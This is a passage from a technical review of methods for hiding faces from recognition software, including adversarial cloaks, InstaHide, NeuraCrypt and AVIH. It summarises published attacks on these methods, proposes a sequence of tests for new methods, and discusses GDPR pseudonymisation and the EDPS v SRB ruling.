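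Zhang and colleagues also didn't test ARFP against a recogniser retrained on protected images, the attack that defeated Fawkes and LowKey. ARFP may resist it better. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had suggested that secret randomness for each user might stop a recogniser trained on some people's cloaks from working on other people's cloaks, but they described designing such a cloak as an open problem. ARFP's key could provide that randomness, and anyone with the software could test this by cloaking public photographs under thousands of keys and retraining a recogniser on them.

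In the tests, every face was aligned, cropped and reduced to 112 pixels square before ARFP cloaked it. With a real album, the platform would receive the whole photograph and align and crop it itself, a step that weakened many cloaks in Parlayıcı and colleagues' tests. The eight recognisers were also conventional networks of the kind that LowKey fooled in 2021, and none was like the adapted CLIP that identified faces despite LowKey's cloaks. A newer recogniser may be able to identify a face without removing the cloak, and even a perfect key would not prevent that.

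## Images scrambled for people but usable by a model

Some systems do the opposite of a cloak, producing pictures that look like noise to people but that a chosen recogniser can still read. A camera could send such pictures to a cloud service for labelling, and a thief or curious employee would learn little by looking at them. These systems don't help a parent who wants to stop Google from recognising their children. But their designers have often defined privacy more precisely than the makers of cloaks, and two teams published challenges inviting others to break their systems. The attacks that followed are some of the best evidence on how well neural networks hide pictures.

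### A deobfuscator that is the attacker

*Privacy Aware Offloading of Deep Neural Networks* (Leroux, Verbelen and colleagues, 2018) describes a system from Ghent University for small devices that cannot run a large classifier. An obfuscator of about 1.2 MB runs on the device and scrambles each picture. A classifier in the cloud, trained only on ordinary pictures, then labels the scrambled picture.

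A third network, called the deobfuscator, tries to rebuild the original from the protected picture. It acts as the restoration attacker and is used only for training and testing, whereas in most designs a deobfuscator serves an authorised viewer. People cannot read the protected picture and nobody is meant to restore it, so an owner who wants the photograph has to keep the original.

Training uses two losses:

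L_c = −log(the probability that the classifier gives to the right label)

L_r = the distance between the original and the deobfuscator's reconstruction

The obfuscator learns to lower L_c and raise L_r, while the deobfuscator learns to lower L_r. The classifier stays fixed. ARFP also trains against an attacker, but it has to preserve enough information for a key holder to restore the face. The Ghent obfuscator has no key holder, so it can discard anything the classifier doesn't need.

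On CIFAR-10's small pictures, obfuscation lowered the accuracy of four classifiers by 4 to 5 percentage points. ResNet-50, for example, fell from 95.1% to 90.2%. The deobfuscator's reconstructions showed the background colour and the location of the object, but no detail. They show only that one small network, trained alongside the obfuscator, failed to recover the originals, although Leroux and colleagues present them as proof that nobody can. A new attacker might do better, as with Abadi and Andersen's codes, but Leroux's team reports no test with one. The system also has no key, so anyone with the obfuscator could make unlimited pairs of original and obfuscated images to train an attacker.

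Accuracy on the protected pictures depended heavily on the particular classifier. An obfuscator trained with one ResNet-18 gave 89.8% accuracy with that network, but 53.8% with a second ResNet-18 that differed only in its random starting values, and 30.6% with GoogLeNet. Random guessing would give 10%.

*Catch-Only-One* (2025) is designed so that only one authorised model can use a picture. It changes the picture only in directions to which that model is insensitive. At a setting strong enough to obscure the picture, the authorised ResNet-50 lost only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet. The owner has to keep a clean copy if people need to see the picture.

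Someone who has the authorised model may be able to recover the picture from the model's intermediate values. *DRAG* (2025) uses a diffusion model to turn a recogniser's intermediate values back into pictures. With a diffusion model trained only on bedrooms, it rebuilt other kinds of pictures from the earliest layer of CLIP with an MS-SSIM (SSIM computed at several scales) of 0.97. It also worked against two defences meant to remove private information from these values, at least at their weaker settings. *DRAG* did not test pictures made by *Catch-Only-One*, but a model that still classifies those pictures almost perfectly must extract a good deal of information from them.

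### AVIH: noise with the right embedding

Adversarial Visual Information Hiding (AVIH), presented at the ICCV conference in 2023, also lets the owner restore the original images, using a private network called the key model. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2022) designed it in *Hiding Visual Information via Obfuscating Adversarial Perturbations* for face-recognition services that keep a gallery of named portraits in the cloud. The stored portraits look like noise to people, but the service can still match new faces against them.

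AVIH turns the usual adversarial perturbation around: it looks for a very different picture that gives the same output. It starts with random pixels and adjusts them step by step to reduce

L_AVIH = L_t + λ · L_v + μ · L_g

where λ and μ are weights.

- L_t is the squared distance between the embeddings that the service's recogniser gives to the original and to the protected picture.
- L_g is the squared pixel difference between the original and the key model's output.
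- L_v, the variance consistency loss, measures the visible structure left in the protected picture.

To calculate L_v, the software slides a window of 4 by 4 pixels across each colour channel, one pixel at a time, and adds up the 16 values at each position. The loss is the variance of these sums, added over the three channels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a window on dark hair might add up to 2 and one on a white wall to 15, so a portrait has a high variance. In fine noise, every window adds up to about 8. Lowering the variance therefore removes outlines that someone could see by squinting at the picture.

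Su's team first tried rewarding pixel distance from the original (L_d). The pictures showed a clear outline of the face, even though their SSIM was lower, which should mean better hiding.

Su and colleagues trained the key model only to reproduce its input, using about 12,900 celebrity portraits. Like any neural network, it responds oddly to some unusual inputs, and AVIH searches for noise that makes this particular network output the original portrait. A network trained in the same way from different random starting values responds oddly in different ways. In a test with 16 such networks, none could restore pictures made with another.

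The table gives results on the LFW portraits. "Protected gallery" means that AVIH had replaced every portrait in the gallery with noise.

| Service's recogniser | Accuracy, original gallery | Accuracy, protected gallery | SSIM, protected | SSIM, restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaFace | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.028 | 0.893 |
| ArcFace | 96.5% | 96.5% | 0.030 | 0.903 |
| CosFace | 89.4% | 89.3% | 0.028 | 0.899 |
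| SphereFace | 80.3% | 80.6% | 0.029 | 0.906 |

Recognition barely changes, and the owner gets back a recognisable but imperfect copy. Adding noise of about 10 grey levels to the protected picture lowered the copy's SSIM from 0.93 to 0.81. AVIH also needs the complete internals of the service's recogniser, which Google does not give its users. Su and colleagues acknowledge this requirement as a limitation.

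AVIH also does not hide who is in the picture from anyone who has that recogniser. The protected and original embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.99, so a thief who steals both the gallery and the recogniser can compare the protected images with named photographs from the web to identify the people in them.

### Restoring AVIH pictures without the key

Su and colleagues tried one attack on their own system. They assumed that many originals had leaked along with their protected versions, and trained a network to restore the originals from the protected versions. The network could restore other pictures protected with the same key model, but not pictures protected with different ones. They advised changing key models more often.

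The attack in *Unveiling Hidden Visual Information* (Jang, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) uses the protected pictures, the service's recogniser and a collection of unrelated faces. It needs no leaked originals. An attacker who broke into the cloud server would find both the protected pictures and the recogniser there.

The attack exploits the property that makes AVIH useful. The protected picture has nearly the same embedding as the hidden face, so the attacker knows what embedding a correct restoration should have. Jang's team trained a substitute key model to produce pictures with that embedding. On its own, this gave noisy images that matched the embedding but didn't look like the person. Two additions helped:

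- Before computing the embedding, the software randomly flips, pads and crops the restored picture. A real face keeps roughly the same embedding after such changes, but a fragile pattern of noise does not.
- A second network compares small patches of the restored pictures with patches of real faces, and training penalises patches that look artificial.

When 3% of the pictures shared a key, 30% of restored faces from the AgeDB-30 collection matched the right person with neither addition, about 55% did with either one, and 75% did with both.

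The next table shows how the number of pictures sharing a key model affected the attack on LFW. The match rate is for a recogniser other than the one AVIH targeted, at a threshold that accepts 1% of false matches. The percentages of pictures are apparently out of the 1,000 set aside for training the attacker, so 3% would be 30 pictures. Jang's team measured the results on 1,000 other pictures.

| Pictures tested | Matched to the right person | PSNR |
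|---|---|---|
| Restored by the attacker, 1% share a key | 61.2% | 9.1 dB |
| Restored by the attacker, 3% share a key | 82.5% | 12.4 dB |
| Restored by the attacker, 10% share a key | 73.7% | 11.2 dB |
| Restored by the attacker, 70% share a key | 97.0% | 13.4 dB |
| Restored with the real key model | 99.8% | 23.1 dB |
| Protected, not restored | 14.9% | 2.1 dB |

Unrelated faces matched 3.6% of the time. The dip at 10% probably reflects failed training runs, because the results there had a standard deviation of 34 percentage points.

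Jang and colleagues conclude that the attack succeeds when as little as 1% of the gallery shares a key, though they describe the faces restored at that level as distorted and hard to recognise. They also call the restoration quality at 3% comparable to that of the real key model. That is generous, since the error is about 61 grey levels at 3% (12.4 dB) and about 18 with the real key model (23.1 dB). But the attacker can identify most of the people without an accurate copy. If a parent protected an album of 700 portraits with one key model, the attacker would have about as many examples as in the 70% test.

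The attack did less well on pictures of whole people and of vehicles. When 70% shared a key, the closest match was correct for 77% of the restored pedestrians and 52% of the restored vehicles, compared with 91% and 90% for the originals. When only 1% shared a key, it was correct for no more than 2% of either.

A separate key model for every picture would leave the attacker very little to learn from, but would take too much space. Jang's team used a standard U-Net as the key model, which has about 31 million parameters and is far larger than a typical photograph. An owner with room for one per picture could store the originals instead. The team proposes giving each picture its own key image. Restoration would then need both the key model and the right key image, and a wrong pairing would produce a different natural-looking picture. The team left this for future work, so nobody has shown that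 it would stop the attack.

### InstaHide: mix the pictures and flip the signs

AVIH works with one existing recogniser. A more ambitious idea, called *instance encoding*, is to publish a scrambled dataset that anyone can use to train a new recogniser. Hospitals, for example, could pool their scans without showing them to each other.

Huang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *InstaHide*, proposed a simple way to do this. It blends each private picture with several others, then flips the sign of randomly chosen pixels. The pixel values are centred on zero, so dark pixels are negative and bright ones positive. Here is a four-pixel example with just two pictures, blended in proportions of 0.6 and 0.4:

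| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private picture | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Other picture | 0.1 | −0.7 | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| Blend | 0.34 | −0.46 | 0.36 | −0.20 |
| Random sign | − | + | − | − |
| Published | −0.34 | −0.46 | −0.36 | 0.20 |

The stronger version blends four or six pictures, two of them private and the rest from a large public collection. It blends their labels in the same proportions, so a published label might be "0.3 cat, 0.2 ship". Each private picture appears in many encodings, each with a new choice of other pictures, proportions and signs. Huang's team described these random choices as a one-time key, but nobody uses the key to restore the pictures. As in the Ghent design, people can neither make out the pictures nor restore them.

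Huang and colleagues had shown that blending alone was insecure, and relied on the signs to fix this. They argued that an attacker would have to search through combinations of public pictures, which becomes impractical when a blend contains four or more pictures. They did not claim that InstaHide was as strong as standard encryption. They released a challenge of 5,000 encodings made from 100 private pictures. InstaHide won second place in the 2020 Bell Labs Prize.

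Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, used a three-stage attack to solve the challenge in under an hour and recovered nearly identical copies of all 100 pictures.

1. The software removes all the signs. In the example this leaves 0.34, 0.46, 0.36 and 0.20. Random signs carry no information, so the attacker loses nothing by discarding them. Huang's team had pointed out that flipping signs at random amounts to publishing only the absolute values.
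2. A neural network judges whether two encodings contain the same private picture. Carlini's team trained it on encodings that they had made from public pictures, and it was right 91% of the time, or 96% when it could compare an encoding with four others. The software uses these judgements to sort the 5,000 encodings into 100 overlapping groups, one for each private picture.
3. The blended labels reveal most of the proportions. At each pixel position, the attacker then has 5,000 equations in 100 unknown private values, with the public pictures acting as random noise. The software searches for the private values that leave the least noise unexplained.

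The released challenge did not include the original pictures. To check their copies, Carlini's team obtained the originals through a separate attack on the random number generator in the InstaHide software. All the pictures were only 32 by 32 pixels.

Blending in more pictures makes the third stage easier, because the sum of many public pictures behaves more like simple random noise. Rajabi and colleagues had similarly found that adding overlays in k-RTIO reduced the protection.

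An attacker can recover private pictures even when only one encoding of each is published. With access to the public collection, the attacker can train a network to guess the missing signs, then find the public pictures in the blend and subtract them. In a test on blends of four pictures, this method identified all three public ones in 69% of cases, and what remained was usually a near-perfect copy of the private one. Huang's team later added a note to their paper that the security analysis might need revision.

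### NeuraCrypt: a secret random network

*NeuraCrypt* (Yala, Esfahanizadeh and colleagues, 2021) replaced InstaHide's blending with a secret neural network. A hospital could publish encoded X-rays with their diagnoses, and anyone could train a model on them. Only the hospital could use the model on new patients, because only it could encode their X-rays the same way.

The hospital's network has random weights and is never trained. It cuts each X-ray into patches and passes each patch through several layers, which multiply the values by random numbers and set negative results to zero. It then adds fixed numbers that depend on the patch's position, applies a final random layer, and shuffles the patches into a new order for each X-ray. The network is a key in that it is secret, but the design includes no way to restore the X-rays, so the hospital keeps the originals.

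Yala's team proved that a different, idealised scheme, which swaps every possible X-ray for a randomly chosen one with the same diagnosis, was perfectly private. The published pictures then reveal only the diagnoses, even to an attacker with unlimited computing power. Nobody can build this scheme, because it requires a list of all possible X-rays and their correct diagnoses. The team offered the random network as an approximation and said that their proof did not cover it.

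They also set two challenges. In the first, the attacker gets a set of original X-rays and their encodings in shuffled order, and has to match each X-ray to its encoding. In *NeuraCrypt is not private*, Carlini, Garg and colleagues (2021) matched all 14,643 pairs correctly in under six hours on one machine.

Using random networks of their own, they first trained a model to judge whether an original patch and an encoded patch belonged together. It was right up to 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They then combined the judgements for all the patches to score each pair of whole pictures, but with thousands of candidates for every X-ray, only a few percent of the resulting matches were correct.

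The numbers added for each position were a second clue because they left a trace in the output. The software used this trace to line up patches from the same position and undo the shuffling. That improved the matches, which in turn helped correct the remaining errors in the patch order. As these steps repeated, the share of correct matches rose from about 2% to 50% and then to 100%.

Once the attacker has matched originals to their encodings, they can also work out the secret network. Each X-ray produces 256 encoded patches of 2,048 numbers each, or about 524,000 numbers. The network has roughly 30 million parameters, so about 60 matched pairs are enough to determine them.

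Yala's team replied that no real attacker would have all the originals, because an attacker who did would have nothing left to steal. Their second challenge, which they consider realistic, gives the attacker only the encodings and similar X-rays from elsewhere. Nobody had solved it when they wrote, and Carlini and colleagues agreed that their own attack did not work in that setting. But Carlini's group answered that patients can obtain their own scans and so know at least one original, and that some plainly insecure schemes would pass the second challenge. They also warned, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did about cloaks, that a better attack could still expose the published data years later.

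Both sides have a point about X-rays. With a family album, an attacker is quite likely to have some of the originals.

*PEOPL* (2023), a follow-up, argues that the theoretical objections to such schemes rest on assumptions that don't hold for its random encoders. But it concedes that surviving a set of attacks does not guarantee privacy.

### The privacy game

Carlini's InstaHide paper also asks whether any encoding could do better. It defines privacy with a game, in the style of cryptography:

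1. The attacker picks two pictures with the same label, such as two photographs of dogs.
2. The owner tosses a coin to choose one of them, and encodes it.
3. The attacker sees the encoding and guesses which picture it came from.

The pictures must have the same label because the encoding is allowed to reveal the label. The attacker's *advantage* is how much more often they answer "the first" when it really is the first than when it is the second. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for an attacker who is always right. (The paper defines advantage as the success rate minus one half, which is half as large, but its proofs use the version given here.)

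In another version of the game, the owner encodes a whole dataset of *n* pictures, and the attacker has to work out which of two candidates it includes. Carlini and colleagues prove that some attacker has an advantage of at least

(0.99 − 2δ) / 3n

The proof makes three main assumptions:

- There are at least two different ways of labelling the pictures, each of which splits them evenly into two classes.
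- A model trained on the encoded data labels ordinary pictures with at least 51% accuracy, except with probability δ. This must also hold if someone swaps the two labels.
- The encoder knows nothing about the labelling rule beyond the labels in the dataset.

The argument starts with two datasets that have opposite labels. Anyone can tell their encodings apart by training a model on each and comparing the models' predictions. Replacing one picture at a time turns the first dataset into the second in about 3n steps. Since the encodings of the first and last datasets are easy to tell apart, at least one step must make a detectable difference.

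For an album of 700 pictures, this guarantees an attacker an advantage of only about 0.0005. That is enough to rule out the near-perfect secrecy of good encryption, but an attacker with no more than this advantage would learn almost nothing.

The result for single pictures is much stronger. It applies if models trained on the encodings can learn to answer many unrelated yes-or-no questions about the encoded pictures. The attacker trains one model per question, collects their answers for the mystery encoding, and compares them with the truth about the first candidate. The advantage is at least

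0.99 − ε/γ

where ε is the models' error rate and γ is the share of answers on which a random picture would almost always differ from any given list. Suppose there are 200 questions, each splitting the pictures evenly, and the models are wrong 10% of the time. A random picture would almost always differ on at least 40% of the answers. The advantage is then at least 0.99 − 0.1/0.4 = 0.74, so the attacker guesses correctly at least 87% of the time. An encoding that lets others learn many things about a picture also gives them enough to pick it out.

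An encoder built for a single question could avoid this by publishing only the answer. But then it must be able to work out the answer itself, and Carlini and colleagues prove that one can extract an almost perfect classifier from any such encoder that is both useful and private. The NeuraCrypt attackers made a similar argument against Yala's idealised scheme, that anyone who could build it could also diagnose X-rays almost perfectly after seeing two labelled examples.

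### Does the result apply to hiding and restoring?

The impossibility result does not apply to a system that only has to hide a photograph and restore it for a key holder, because the proofs assume that strangers can train a useful model on the encodings. Ordinary encryption does not let strangers do this, but it hides a photograph and restores it exactly, so no general theorem can rule out doing both. Whether P3 and the password-based face systems succeed depends on their individual designs.

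The InstaHide paper did not consider encoders with secret keys. The NeuraCrypt paper extends the attacks to keyed encoders, provided that the encodings are still useful for training and the attacker can have other pictures of their choice encoded under the same key.

An attacker who has the service's recogniser can win the game against AVIH by computing the embeddings of both candidates and checking which one matches the embedding of the protected picture. With a cloaked photograph, the attacker only has to look at it. A system that keeps pictures usable by people or by a model can therefore offer only a weaker kind of privacy.

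Systems usually aim to prevent reconstruction, a goal the theorems do not rule out. *Bit-ViP* (2026), a system for training activity recognisers in the cloud on scrambled pictures, claims only to prevent exact or near-exact recovery. This is a modest claim, since Jang's restored faces were far from exact and most of them still matched the right person.

Other researchers have tried to prove limits on how accurate a reconstruction can be. *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information* (2023) gives a lower bound on the average squared pixel error of any attacker's reconstruction, even if the attacker knows the encoder and what typical pictures look like. The bound requires the encoder to add random noise. *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding* (Hwang, Li and Maeng, 2026) improves the bound by considering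 separately each direction in which a picture can vary.

Suppose an encoder preserves one direction with strength 100 and another with strength 1. If we leave out what the attacker knows about typical pictures, the older formula divides the number of directions by the total strength, giving 2/101, or about 0.02. The newer formula averages the reciprocals, (1/100 + 1/1)/2, giving about 0.5. The attacker can recover the first direction accurately but not the second, and the older formula barely reflects this.

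The new bounds can also cover similarity measures such as LPIPS, and encoders that add no noise if they consistently discard some directions completely. Hwang and colleagues tested the bounds only on MNIST and CIFAR-10, adding a little noise to the images to meet the mathematical assumptions.

These bounds are of little use to an owner who wants the photograph back, because a reversible encoder has to preserve every direction. Without added noise, the error they guarantee for such an encoder is zero. The bounds are also derived for an attacker who knows the whole encoder, including any key, so they don't measure how well a secret key protects a picture.

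## Independent tests of whether a hidden face can be recovered

The people who design a face-hiding method usually also choose the attacks used to test it. A few comparative studies have instead run the same tests on methods from many teams.

### Fantômas: one attacker against fifteen methods

*Fantômas* (Todt, Hanisch and Strufe, 2024) tried to reverse fifteen methods of hiding faces. Six were simple: a black bar over the eyes, noise, blurring, pixelation, and two ways of shuffling the picture. The others were Fawkes, k-RTIO, three methods based on differential privacy (DP-Pix, Snow and one that samples pixels), two that blend each face with nine similar ones, and two that replace the face with a generated one (DeepPrivacy and CIAGAN). Only k-RTIO and one of the shuffling methods, Pixel Relocation, let an owner restore the picture with a key.

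The attacker could run photographs through the protection software without knowing how it worked. Todt and colleagues trained a network to restore protected faces, using pairs of original and protected pictures of 4,500 celebrities. They then restored protected pictures of 300 other people and used ordinary recognisers to match the results to unprotected photographs. Averaged over all fifteen methods, the recognisers identified 49.2% of the faces, compared with 0.33% for guessing.

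Eleven methods were at least partly reversible. After restoration, shuffled faces were almost as recognisable as ordinary photographs, and so were faces obscured by Snow, which turns random pixels grey. Restoration recovered very little from faces hidden by the pixel-sampling method. The four methods that blend or replace faces resisted restoration, and identification afterwards never exceeded 15%.

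The attacking network was deliberately simple. It shrank the picture, passed it through one layer that connected every position to every other, and enlarged it again. Without that middle layer, the network could combine only neighbouring pixels and failed to undo shuffled blocks. Pix2Pix, a standard network for turning one kind of picture into another, also failed to undo them. An attack may therefore fail only because the attacker chose an unsuitable network.

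Both keyed methods were among the eleven. With Pixel Relocation, the attacker's pairs used the same secret shuffle as the victims' pictures, so the attacker could learn the shuffle without having the key. k-RTIO gives every picture a different overlay, but the network still removed enough of it to help the recognisers. The network's training pairs came from the same software as the victims' pictures, presumably with the same key and overlay pictures.

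Todt and colleagues advise designers to remove identifying information and replace it, because an attacker can often reconstruct what a method only obscures. Designers can't follow this advice completely if the owner needs to recover the photograph, because the identifying information has to be kept somewhere.

In a survey of 450 social media users, Fawkes pictures looked the most natural of the fifteen methods, but Fawkes was also among the easiest to reverse. DeepPrivacy's invented faces were hard to reverse and still scored above average for naturalness.

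### How a test can flatter a method

In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Hanisch, Todt and colleagues (2023), the same group with two more researchers, argue that published protection figures tend to be too high because designers borrowed their tests from face recognition research. Good tests in that field make recognition difficult, whereas a good test of protection should make it easy.

The most serious mistake in testing these methods is to use a recogniser that was never trained on protected pictures. Hanisch and colleagues tested ten of the methods on photographs of 1,000 celebrities. Ordinary recognisers identified fewer than 30% of the faces under every method except Fawkes, even when the reference photographs were protected too. The team then retrained one recogniser, ArcFace, on protected pictures of 9,000 other people, and it identified more than 60% of faces protected by blurring, Snow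 or Fawkes. Only CIAGAN, pixel sampling and blending kept the retrained ArcFace below 30%.

The retrained recogniser's accuracy against k-RTIO was close to 60%. Rajabi and colleagues had tested retraining only on small pictures of objects, where the threat seemed modest. The later test used larger blocks than they recommend, which may have helped the recogniser, but it also used a slightly stronger overlay.

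Relying on one recogniser is also risky. On ordinary photographs, Eigenface, the 1991 method, was the worst of those tested, but it did better than most of the others on blurred and DP-Pix faces.

Tests with many candidates can also overstate how well a face is hidden, because the more people a recogniser has to choose from, the more likely it is that somebody else resembles the person in the picture. A platform sorting a family album may have only a dozen candidates. When Hanisch and colleagues gave the retrained recogniser three randomly chosen candidates, it was right about 60% of the time on blended faces, the best-protected kind, compared with 33% for guessing. Accuracy rose to about 90% when they picked three people who were easy to tell apart. A toddler, a father and a grandmother in a family album are probably closer to the easy case.

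In *A Framework for Evaluating Image Obfuscation under Deep Learning-Assisted Privacy Attacks*, Tekli, Al Bouna and colleagues tested two attacks on blurred faces of 854 celebrities. One used a retrained recogniser, and the other restored the faces before using an ordinary recogniser. They counted a person as identified if the attack named at least two of five test pictures correctly. The retrained recogniser identified 692 people, while the restoration attack identified 135.

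Todt's team had usually found the opposite. But they had given ordinary recognisers protected reference photographs without retraining the networks, which made restoration look better by comparison. In Tekli and colleagues' test, the recogniser used after restoration had not been trained on restored faces, which put restoration at a disadvantage. A fair comparison needs strong versions of both attacks.

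### How Private is Private?

In the largest recent comparison, *How Private is Private?* (October 2026), Wei, Yu and colleagues tested twelve methods on 99,928 pictures of 2,069 people. They drew the pictures from four large face collections, sharpened the low-resolution ones with restoration software, and balanced the selection by sex and ethnicity. They used separate video collections to test whether software could still read fleeting expressions and the pulse, which appears as tiny changes in skin colour.

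Five of the methods add adversarial perturbations: PGD, MI-FGSM, TI-DIM, TIP-IM and Chameleon, which ARFP builds on. Another five use generators trained against a network meant to detect fakes. Of these, CIAGAN and G2Face replace the face, AMT-GAN and Adv-Makeup add make-up, and DeID-rPPG is designed to preserve the pulse. The remaining two, DiffAM and WeakenDiff, use diffusion models.

None of the twelve uses an owner's key. G2Face is reversible without one, and Wei and colleagues scored only its protected pictures.

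Their privacy score compares the embeddings of the original and the protected face:

P = ½ · (1 − cosine similarity)

They average this over three recognisers, ArcFace, CosFace and AdaFace. The quality score Q gives equal weight to similarity to the original, measured with LPIPS, and to an automatic measure of naturalness. Three utility scores check whether software still gets the same answers from the protected face as from the original. U₁ covers age, sex, ethnicity, expression and the positions of facial features, U₂ covers gaze and fleeting expressions, and U₃ covers the pulse. The overall score, HiFD, is the harmonic mean of all five:

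HiFD = 5 / (1/P + 1/Q + 1/U₁ + 1/U₂ + 1/U₃)

This makes the combined score low whenever any one measure is very low. Adv-Makeup has a privacy score of 0.012, so the first fraction alone is 83 and its HiFD is 0.056. A simple average would have ranked it first, even though it provides almost no privacy.

In the table, "hidden" is the percentage of protected faces that the three recognisers together no longer matched to the original, with the threshold set to accept one stranger in a thousand. The last two columns come from a study in which 22 people rated from 1 to 5 how natural the pictures looked and judged whether the original and protected pictures showed the same person.

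| Method | HiFD | Hidden, % | Q | Naturalness | Judged the same person, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIP-IM | 0.607 | 93.0 | 0.446 | 1.55 | 90.9 |
| TI-DIM | 0.509 | 93.5 | 0.342 | 1.32 | 88.6 |
| Chameleon | 0.508 | 27.0 | 0.474 | 2.20 | 93.2 |
| G2Face | 0.400 | 1.0 | 0.443 | 1.23 | 61.4 |
| DiffAM | 0.394 | 0.4 | 0.471 | 1.15 | 63.6 |
| CIAGAN | 0.369 | 95.9 | 0.276 | 1.20 | 11.4 |
| MI-FGSM | 0.343 | 8.0 | 0.360 | 3.12 | 97.7 |
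| WeakenDiff | 0.332 | 0.1 | 0.371 | 2.26 | 79.5 |
| PGD | 0.321 | 7.9 | 0.362 | 3.35 | 100.0 |
| AMT-GAN | 0.282 | 0.2 | 0.481 | 1.98 | 72.7 |
| DeID-rPPG | 0.061 | 0.0 | 0.407 | 2.36 | 97.7 |
| Adv-Makeup | 0.056 | 0.0 | 0.524 | 3.27 | 97.7 |

Only three methods, TIP-IM, TI-DIM and CIAGAN, hid most faces. Each hid at least 93% of them, but their pictures scored between 1.20 and 1.55 for naturalness, compared with 3.32 for untouched pictures. The three methods whose pictures looked as natural as untouched ones each hid no more than 8% of faces.

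A parent who wants relatives, but not machines, to recognise the children would have to choose between TIP-IM and TI-DIM and accept visibly damaged photographs. With TIP-IM, about 49 portraits in an album of 700 would still match, or about 92 against AdaFace alone, the hardest of the three recognisers to fool.

The quality score barely reflects this trade-off. Its ranking of the methods barely correlated with people's ratings of naturalness (0.09, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Raters could not tell PGD's pictures from untouched ones, yet those pictures got a lower quality score than TIP-IM's. The human study was small and its raters often disagreed about naturalness, but the differences between the best and worst methods are large.

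HiFD is also a poor guide for a family. It gives the pulse as much weight as privacy, although few parents mind if software can't read a pulse from their videos. Unrelated faces have a cosine similarity near 0, which gives a privacy score (P) of only about 0.5. A method that hid everyone and scored perfectly on everything else would therefore get a HiFD of only about 0.83. Wei and colleagues emphasise that even the best method reached only 0.607, but part of that shortfall comes from the formula.

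Wei's team found that 99% of the faces protected by G2Face still matched the right person, whereas Labarbarie and colleagues had found that at most 1.1% did. Wei's team compared each protected face with the photograph it came from, which is easier to match than the different photograph Labarbarie's team used, but this probably doesn't explain such a large gap. The two teams may also have run the software differently. Because Wei's team used the original photographs, the "hidden" figures for all twelve methods probably understate somewhat how well they would protect an album whose originals the platform has never seen.

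The figures are optimistic in another respect, because Wei and colleagues used only stock recognisers and did not try to restore the faces. TIP-IM's 93% is therefore untested against the attacks that broke Fawkes and k-RTIO. CIAGAN is the only method that did well in all three comparisons, but people no longer recognise the person in its pictures.

### Five tests, in order

These studies suggest a sequence of tests for any new method. A method that fails an early test doesn't need the later ones.

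1. **An unmodified recogniser.** The tester matches protected faces to other, unprotected photographs of the same people, using several current recognisers and a stated rate of false matches. This exposes methods that don't work at all, such as Adv-Makeup. Passing shows only that the pictures are unfamiliar to the recognisers.
2. **A retrained recogniser.** The tester protects public photographs under many random keys and trains a recogniser on them, as McPherson and colleagues did with P3. This detects identifying information that has survived in an altered form. The test should include small groups of people who look different from each other, as families do.
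3. **A trained restoration attacker.** A network learns from the same public pairs to rebuild the originals, and an ordinary recogniser then tries to identify the results. This shows whether a stranger could see the hidden picture as well as name the person in it. It can't replace retraining, which worked on pixelated digits in Meta's *Privacy Blur* tests where reversal failed.
4. **An attacker with pairs from the same key.** The tester gives the attacker some of the victim's originals along with their protected versions, starting with one pair and then adding more. If this attack works when the previous one failed, the key does protect the album, but only until some originals leak. Pixel Relocation fails here because its key always produces the same shuffle.
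5. **A newer recogniser.** The tester keeps the protected files and tries them on recognisers released after the method was designed, including general vision models. This detects protection that depends on the weaknesses of particular networks. DiffAM's designers had tuned it against four older recognisers, and it hid 0.4% of faces from the three in Wei's test.

Entering wrong keys into the designers' own deobfuscator, the usual test for password-based systems, doesn't replace any of these.

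None of the three teams ran the whole sequence of tests. Hanisch's team ran the first two, and Wei's team ran only the first. Todt's team ran the first, and their restoration attack on the two keyed methods was close to the fourth because the pairs came from the same software that protected the victims.

### Pseudonymous or anonymous?

Researchers often call these systems "reversible anonymisation", which is close to a contradiction in European law. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), data are *pseudonymised* if linking them to a person requires additional information that someone keeps separately and securely. Such data are still personal data for whoever can make the link. Data are *anonymous*, and outside the regulation, only if nobody can identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. A company that replaces faces and keeps the key has pseudonymised the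 photographs, so it still has obligations under the GDPR to the people in them.

The EU's Court of Justice addressed a question similar to that of a recipient without the key in *EDPS v SRB* on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which handles failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. According to datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement*, it replaced their names with random codes that only it could link back. It then sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte without telling the commenters beforehand. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's own privacy watchdog, ruled that the SRB should have told them.

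In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the CJEU held that pseudonymised data need not be personal data "in all cases and for every person". If pseudonymisation effectively prevents a recipient from identifying people, the data may not be personal data for that recipient. But the Single Resolution Board's duty to inform people depended on whether the Board itself could identify them when it collected their comments. It therefore had to tell them that Deloitte was a possible recipient, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The Court sent the case back to the lower court.

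The case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions. Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR defines personal data and pseudonymisation in the same words, so the ruling also matters for companies.

In November 2025, the European Commission then proposed adding a paragraph to the GDPR that would adopt this approach, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. White & Case (2026) describe the paragraph as making the status of data depend on the means that the particular holder is reasonably likely to use. Kaufmann (2026) reports in *EDPB and EDPS release much-anticipated joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus* that the EU's data protection authorities criticised the new definition in February 2026. The Council, which represents the member states, removed it in a draft the same month, according to IAPP's *EU member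 states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026).

According to an explanatory note from the Council of the EU, most delegations supported the deletion, and the next draft added a separate article on pseudonymisation. The draft of 21 May also omitted the new definition. In June 2026 the proposal was still before the Council, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). At that point, the GDPR's definition was unchanged and the Court's ruling remained the main guide.

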